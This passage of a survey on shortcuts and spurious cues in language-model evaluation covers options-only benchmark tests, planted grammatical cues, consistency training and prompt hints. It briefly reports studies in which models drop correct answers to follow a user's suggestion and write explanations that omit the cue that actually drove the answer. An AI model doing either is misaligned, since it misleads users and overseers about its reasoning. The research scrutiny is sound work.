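The nitrogen example comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. To measure how much the options in modern benchmarks reveal about the right answer, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had a training set, they used it. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half.

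Benchmarks with more options are harder to guess, so the raw scores aren't comparable. If the model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy *a* and the guessing rate *g* give

$$s = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

The last column of the table applies this to the published scores.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options-only accuracy | Implied share *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
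| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This should have made guessing harder, but options-only accuracy rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Machine-written options seem to differ from the right ones in ways a classifier can learn.

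Cleaning a benchmark may not remove its shortcuts either. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a text, and GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of it. Models prompted without the question do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning on the answer options alone, however, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

These scores measure what a model can learn to extract from the options, which is more than an ordinary model would. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. Chandak and colleagues also say that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question. Where they split a test in half, some of the same facts might have appeared in both halves, which would raise the classifier's score without any superficial cue.

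Their remedy is to remove the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. On the 126 questions of GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) that were specific enough to work without options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model they tested scored 60%. Shortcuts explain only part of that loss, because options also help a model that works through the question. It can catch an arithmetic error when its result isn't on the list, or rule out two options and guess between the others.

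*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for performance in actual use, as long as the models reasoned only before they saw the options.

### A giveaway or knowledge?

Models that answer correctly from the options alone may sometimes be using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the options from three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, most of which have four options.

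The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some described shallow tricks, such as choosing "1.5" because it was the messiest number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or inferred what the question was. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% when it chose a wrong one.

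These figures are suggestive, but they could have other causes. A model that picks the right option through a shortcut and then invents a question to fit it will also often come close to the real question. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that some models were trained on the benchmark. They treat the models' explanations as tentative evidence, since the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

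*BenchMarker* (2026) turns the distinction into a test for benchmark makers. It flags a question only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the answer from the options alone, and the question they guess doesn't match the real one. This seems a fair way to find questions that can be solved by a trick. But an item may pass even though its options give away both the question and the answer, so a model could still answer without reading the question.

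In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether removing guessable questions would repair a benchmark. The 11,990 questions, each with four options, came from an official Ukrainian exam for judges.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every item eight times without the question, with the options in random order each time.
2. Ovcharov removed the items that it got right at least five times, along with nine for which it gave too few usable answers. This left 8,128.
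3. Haiku's options-only accuracy fell from 38.3% on the full set to 20.4% on the remaining items, below chance.
4. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, then answered the remaining items without the question and got 51.5% right.

A model can score above chance by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, because "A" was right more often than the other letters. Ovcharov corrected for this by running the test four times, with the right option in a different position each time. A model that ignores the content of the options picks any given position equally often in every run, so its four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%. GPT-5.6 beat that average by 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0. Of the eighteen models not used in the selection, fourteen stayed within 3.1 points of it.

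One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian Civil Code will recognise the first phrase and not the second. That recognition is legal knowledge, so it would be odd to call it a superficial cue. But the exam is supposed to test whether a candidate can match the law to a question, and GPT-5.6 got half the items right without seeing the questions. Ovcharov didn't test lawyers, whose score on the options alone would help settle how much of the model's score reflects ordinary legal expertise.

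Another legal benchmark, LEXam, showed no leak. Its answer options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing without it.

### Do tests on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

A model that relies on patterns specific to one dataset should do worse on another. In Sen and Saffari's experiments, BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 75.6 on that dataset but 41.1 on NewsQA, while BERT trained on NewsQA scored 60.1 on NewsQA. Researchers often take a high score on such out-of-distribution tests as a sign that a model doesn't use shortcuts.

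In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues checked this with ten extractive models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers trained the other five themselves to cover more model families, from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large.

They ranked the models separately by exact match on SQuAD or one of five other datasets, and by reliance on five shortcuts. They measured reliance with the conservative method of Mikula and colleagues, as the percentage by which accuracy drops when a shortcut doesn't apply. The table gives the range of this drop across the ten models.

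| Shortcut | Drop |
|---|---|
| The answer is close to words from the question | 4.1–11.6% |
| The answer is the first name or phrase of the right type | 1.1–3.7% |
| The answer shares rare words with the question | 0.2–3.6% |
| The answer contains words from the question | 0.1–1.5% |
| The answer has a particular length | 10.2–16.8% |

Ordinary models use some of these cues, but far less than the models in the planted-cue experiments do. The largest drop is for answer length, and people show a gap there too.

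To compare two rankings, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's *τ*. Ten models make 45 pairs. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{45}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The pair counts below follow from the researchers' published scores for each model.

| Test dataset | *τ* with freedom from shortcuts | Same order | Opposite order |
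|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 37 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 |

(The paper also prints 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA in a second table. Recalculating from the model scores gives 0.81 and 0.76, so those two are probably misprints. It also cites Jia and Liang for AdversarialQA, but the scores fit a test of 3,000 questions, the size of the human-written AdversarialQA, and not Jia and Liang's distractor test.)

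A model's score on NaturalQuestions was almost no help in judging its use of these shortcuts. The large version of T5 scored highest on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for a large ELECTRA, the model least reliant on shortcuts.

TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD itself is less certain. Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models on each shortcut and averaged the ranks. Averaging the drops instead gives a *τ* of 0.78 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for SQuAD, while SearchQA and NaturalQuestions stay below 0.2. The comparison also covers only ten models, and several are closely related. Part of the agreement may just reflect general ability, since a model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind will tend to have higher scores and smaller drops.

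Other datasets can contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, so the researchers also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its shortcut use on SQuAD's questions:

| Trained on | Average drop |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models but nearly the worst for training one, with a drop about five times that of SQuAD. Part of the difference may arise because the drop is measured as a percentage of the model's accuracy. A gap of 5 points is a 6% drop for a model that gets 85% right and a 10% drop for one that gets 50% right, and a model trained on trivia and tested on SQuAD probably has the lower accuracy. This is unlikely to explain a factor of five, but it makes the figure less exact than it looks.

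### What a benchmark score says about understanding

One defence of benchmark scores is that the known shortcuts explain too little of them. SQuAD scores fall sharply without the passage, and most of the measured drops in ordinary models are a few percent. Models that score higher on SQuAD also tend to rely less on shortcuts. When a model does well on dozens of benchmarks with different authors and formats, a sceptic has to suppose a different giveaway in each. Some apparent giveaways, such as recognising a phrase from the Civil Code, are knowledge that an examiner would want to find.

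The sceptic's best reply is that researchers can measure only the shortcuts they have thought of. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven possible shortcuts and found that five mattered for most of their models. Qwen3-4B reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a set that people had already cleaned, without anyone having to name a cue. Ovcharov's exam appeared clean when tested with the model used to filter it, but not when tested with a stronger one, so a newer model's higher score may come partly from using more cues in the answer options.

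The sceptic seems right that a score by itself supports only a prediction that the model will get about the same share of new questions right if people write them in the same way. BERT's above-human score on SQuAD was good evidence for that prediction only. To conclude that the model understands, one also has to show that no simpler rule would score as well.

An options-only score measures how well a model can do without seeing the question. If a model gets 90% on a test where the options alone are enough to get 39%, most of its right answers needed something from the question. That could still be very little, like the single word that was enough for BERT to get two thirds of its score on NaturalQuestions. A further test is to change a detail that matters, such as the date in a question about ships leaving a harbour, and see whether the model's answer changes with it. If a model keeps passing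 such tests, with changes its developers didn't foresee, there is much stronger evidence that it understands the passage than there is for a model that has a higher score but hasn't been tested this way.

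## False cues in large language models

The earlier experiments gave BERT the biased questions after one round of pre-training. A large language model in the same experiment has already been pre-trained on trillions of words and has usually gone through several further stages of training. Developers typically fine-tune it on example conversations, then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. The model could pick up a cue at any stage, and nobody can search all of the pre-training text for it. The cleanest control is therefore the same model before a given stage, or the same question without the cue.

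Freely written answers also complicate the scoring. BERT has to return a span or an option, but a generative model can write something that isn't an answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Biases, One Circuit* when they tested whether a hint in the prompt could make a model give up a right answer. Four of the six pre-trained models rarely answered correctly when the question was formatted as a chat. They looked resistant to hints because they had almost no right answers to give up. In plain text, where they could answer, the hints often misled them.

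### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the grammar of the training sentences. Every sentence has a pattern of word types, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If sentences about one subject area share a pattern, a model could learn to identify the area from the pattern alone. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

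They built the training data in four steps.

1. They took facts from a collection based on Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, such as country, place of birth or genre.
2. They gave each relation a sentence pattern of its own. For countries, one sentence was "{subject} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {object}".
3. They kept the wording neutral, so that no word such as "located" would reveal the relation.
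4. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these examples, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model had to supply the object.

They then tested each fact with its own relation's sentence and with a sentence from another relation, for example putting a city and its country into the sentence for genres. They also changed the wording in four ways. These are the scores of the versions that had already been through instruction training, with the relation's own sentence first and another relation's sentence second:

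| Wording of the sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words of the same types | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the training wording, switching to the sentence used for another relation lowered the models' scores by between 41 and 54 points, while replacing words with their opposites barely lowered them. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models tied sentence patterns to subject areas, and that the pattern can override the meaning.

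The models clearly learned to use the form of the sentence, but the fourth row is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pattern of word types is the cue. Random words of the same types preserve that pattern, and the paper's criterion requires a high score on them. But the models scored about as low as they did with another relation's sentence, or lower. They may have recognised particular words or phrases that remained after the researchers substituted synonyms and opposites.

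The neutral wording also limits what the drop can prove. "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end in France, the Seine or fashion. Apart from the subject, only the sentence's form indicated which of these the experimenters wanted. Learning that form was the right response to the data, much as looking in the first sentence was for BERT. A reader who saw the genre sentence with "Paris" in it would have no strong reason to answer with a country. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a 13-billion-parameter model to infer the relation from arbitrary wording. It is weaker evidence that the model would misread a question that stated the relation plainly.

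### The same test on released models

To test models that others had trained, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of instruction data that combines existing datasets with fixed sentence templates. They report scores for two of these datasets, one on the sentiment of tweets and one on natural language inference. Neither is question answering in the sense of finding an answer in a passage.

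They couldn't see which templates each model had met in training, so they used its answers as a substitute. If a model got an item right with a certain template, that template counted as familiar for the item, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then reworded the templates and tested again. With synonyms, the scores for familiar and unfamiliar templates were:

| Model | Tweets | Inference |
|---|---|---|
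| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.21 |

The method nearly guarantees a gap, because the familiar templates are the ones the model had just succeeded on, and a synonym changes them only slightly. A model sensitive to wording for any reason would show the same gap, even if its training data had no link between patterns and subject areas.

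The test sets also seem to have been small. On tweets, GPT-4o-mini's four scores for familiar templates (1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88) all match multiples of one eighth, and its scores for unfamiliar templates all match multiples of one ninth, which suggests sets of eight and nine prompts. If so, one more mistake would lower a score by more than ten percentage points.

Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these two datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models. They also found that unfamiliar sentence patterns could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so this kind of false cue may affect safety as well as accuracy.

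### Does a cue survive the next stage of training?

A false cue that a model learns in one stage of training might weaken or strengthen in the next. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with models that rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They fine-tuned the models on 2,019 reviews, using only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't, so a mention of ambiance always went with a positive score. The test set contained 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern.

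After this first stage, the models followed the cue on about 40% of the test reviews on average. Africa and Mani then applied consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers. In most versions, the model labelled further examples and then trained on its own labels. In one version, the model generated three answers to each prompt and kept the one it had given the highest probability.

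For models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the later training had no systematic effect. It weakened the cue's influence in 77 of 163 runs. The methods that used the model's own labels changed the rate of cue-following by an average of 0.3 points. Two other methods trained the model to respond the same way to prompts with and without a misleading addition. One lowered the rate by 13 points on average and the other raised it by almost 10, but neither effect was consistent enough across runs to rule out chance.

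The later reviews probably came from the same filtered collection, which would explain this neutral result. A model that follows the cue labels such reviews correctly, just as a careful reader would, so training on those labels would not change its reliance on the cue.

With two 70-billion-parameter models, later training weakened the cue in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. Africa and Mani treat their results at this size as exploratory. The ten runs came from two models with one random seed each, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent experiments. The word "entrench" in the paper's title refers mainly to another behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, which later training weakened in only 43 of 174 runs.

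### Collecting cues from a model's mistakes

Researchers can look for cues that already mislead a model instead of planting one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for multiple-choice questions about images.

1. They ran GPT-4o on four existing collections of such questions and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong, out of 55,911.
2. They had GPT-4o pick out errors that a misleading feature of the image could explain, which left 1,717. People checked these and accepted 194.
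3. For each of the 194, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, for which the right answer stayed the same. If the question was about the weather, for example, both sets might show a sunny day, but only one would include a person with an umbrella.
4. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 questions, each with its own cue and ten generated images containing it. The last step may have let through some harmless features. A model that gets half of the images right, with or without the feature, would show a gap of at least 30 points about 13% of the time by chance, and each question could pass on any of three models.

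Yang and colleagues tested fifteen models. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them on the original images, on the generated images with the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same collections. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
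| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |

All fifteen models did worse than guessing on the original images, where the best score was 37.9%. This is partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had already got wrong, so its score had to be low, and other models are likely to share many of its mistakes.

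The generated images are a fairer test of the other models, which scored 30 to 50 points lower on these too than on ordinary questions. But the ordinary questions were different and may have been easier. Generated images without the cue would have been a better comparison because they go with the same questions.

Warning a model about misleading features helped more than asking it to reason step by step. On the original images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 25.0% with step-by-step reasoning and to 41.9% with the warning, which is still about the level of guessing.

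Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated images for most of the cues, then tested them on original images with cues left out of training.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, unseen cues | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
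| The same plus ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of using the whole scene instead of relying on the most obvious feature. They interpret the loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions as a sign that some of the models' normal performance had depended on shortcuts.

The models may also have learned a new false cue, as BiDAF did from AddSent. In every generated training image, something prominent pointed to a wrong answer. A model could do well by rejecting whichever option the most striking object suggested. This rule would also work on unseen cues, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the most striking object usually suggests the right answer. Adding ordinary questions to the training recovered about half of the loss, which fits both explanations. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated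 images without the cue would help distinguish between the explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should still do well.

### Cues in the prompt

A false cue can also appear only in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put worked examples before a multiple-choice question and ordered the options so that the answer to every example was "A". When a model switched to "A" on the new question, it was following a pattern irrelevant to the correct answer, and its written explanation often didn't mention that pattern.

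Gupta and colleagues tested related cues on open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is B"). Others contained an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about one option, or a worked example that gave the same question with a wrong answer. The cue always pointed to a wrong option. Chat models switched to the cued option on 4% to 98% of the questions they had answered correctly without the cue, depending on the model and the cue.

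The four cues seem to work through largely the same mechanism. The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, the components that carry information from one word to another. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the cue had changed it. Resetting eight random heads restored it in at most 8%.

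Durrett's argument that fine-tuning gives models many of their bad habits doesn't fit these cues well. Most of the models followed them in plain text straight after pre-training. In the chat format, about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues were enough to make the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B follow the cues as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Over all of their later training, four of six models became less likely to follow cues in plain text. But the habits Durrett had in mind come from patterns in a particular dataset, and his argument may still hold for those.

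Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 tests, the cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to respond to a planted cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to factual questions during training, and the same text later triggered needless web searches on maths problems.

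A model that is unsure could sensibly give some weight to a user who says "I think the answer is B", because the user often has a reason. This is a weaker justification for the behaviour of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which chose the suggested option on 71% of 80 questions even when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong. Without the suggestion, it chose that option 14% of the time.

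Reasoning before answering helped most when the model could work out the answer itself. For one eight-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of correct answers lost to the cue from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Models can also take shortcuts in their written reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial arithmetic problems skipped steps more often when a feature of the problem revealed the solution.

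### Training a model to ignore a suggestion

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tried to remove the effect of a suggested answer on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without the suggestion. The training set had 1,213 questions, and the suggestion always came before the question.

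All four methods made the models follow the suggestion less, but the effect depended on the suggestion's position, as it had with AddSent's distractor sentences. One method reduced Llama's cue-following by 82% when the suggestion came before the answer options, but by only 17% when it came after. The suggestions compared had been about equally effective in both positions before training. The effect of a method based on reinforcement learning depended much less on position in Llama. The training also carried over only weakly to other kinds of cue, such as wrong worked examples.

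The reinforcement-learning method gave Gemma a new bias toward answering "D", which it chose for 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model with this bias will appear to resist any suggestion of A, B or C, even if it has not learned to judge suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues accounted for the bias, much of the method's apparent advantage on Gemma disappeared.

The training also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. Before training, on questions that a model got wrong by itself, it followed both correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn when a cue is correct.

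The training data may not be enough to teach a model to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The suggestion was right in only 239 of the 1,213 training questions, about one in five, while a random pick among four options would be right one time in four. Learning to ignore it was therefore reasonable. A model that can't answer a question also has little basis for judging a suggested answer. The data would probably need to include some sign of which suggestions to trust, such as a reason given with the suggestion.

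### Model size

In the experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, using a larger or better pre-trained model often worked better than debiasing. The evidence from large language models is less consistent. Shaib tested three sizes of OLMo-2 and found no trend with size in how much performance dropped when the sentence came from another relation, though the larger models handled paraphrases of the right relation's sentence better.

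Results on the image questions are also mixed. On the generated images with cues, GPT-4o scored twice as high as GPT-4o-mini, but Llama 3.2 did slightly worse with 90 billion parameters than with 11 billion, and Qwen 2.5 did equally well with 7 and 32 billion. These models differ in more than size, and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models. Africa and Mani's larger models lost the ambiance cue more readily in later training, but that result is based on two models.

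Gupta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased cue-following in smaller models but not in a 70-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that size protects a model, because the training changed the larger model's weights 45 times less than the eight-billion-parameter version's.

The closest equivalent of Shinoda's work on BERT and RoBERTa would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on multiple-choice questions with a planted cue. Neither these experiments nor Ali and colleagues' pruning experiments included this test.

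None of the planted-cue experiments in this section tested a current frontier model either. Ovcharov's options-only test included GPT-5.6, but it involved no planted cue. BERT's scores on the first-sentence questions don't show how thoroughly a frontier model fine-tuned on the same questions would learn the cue, because BERT is a far smaller network and could only choose a span of the passage.
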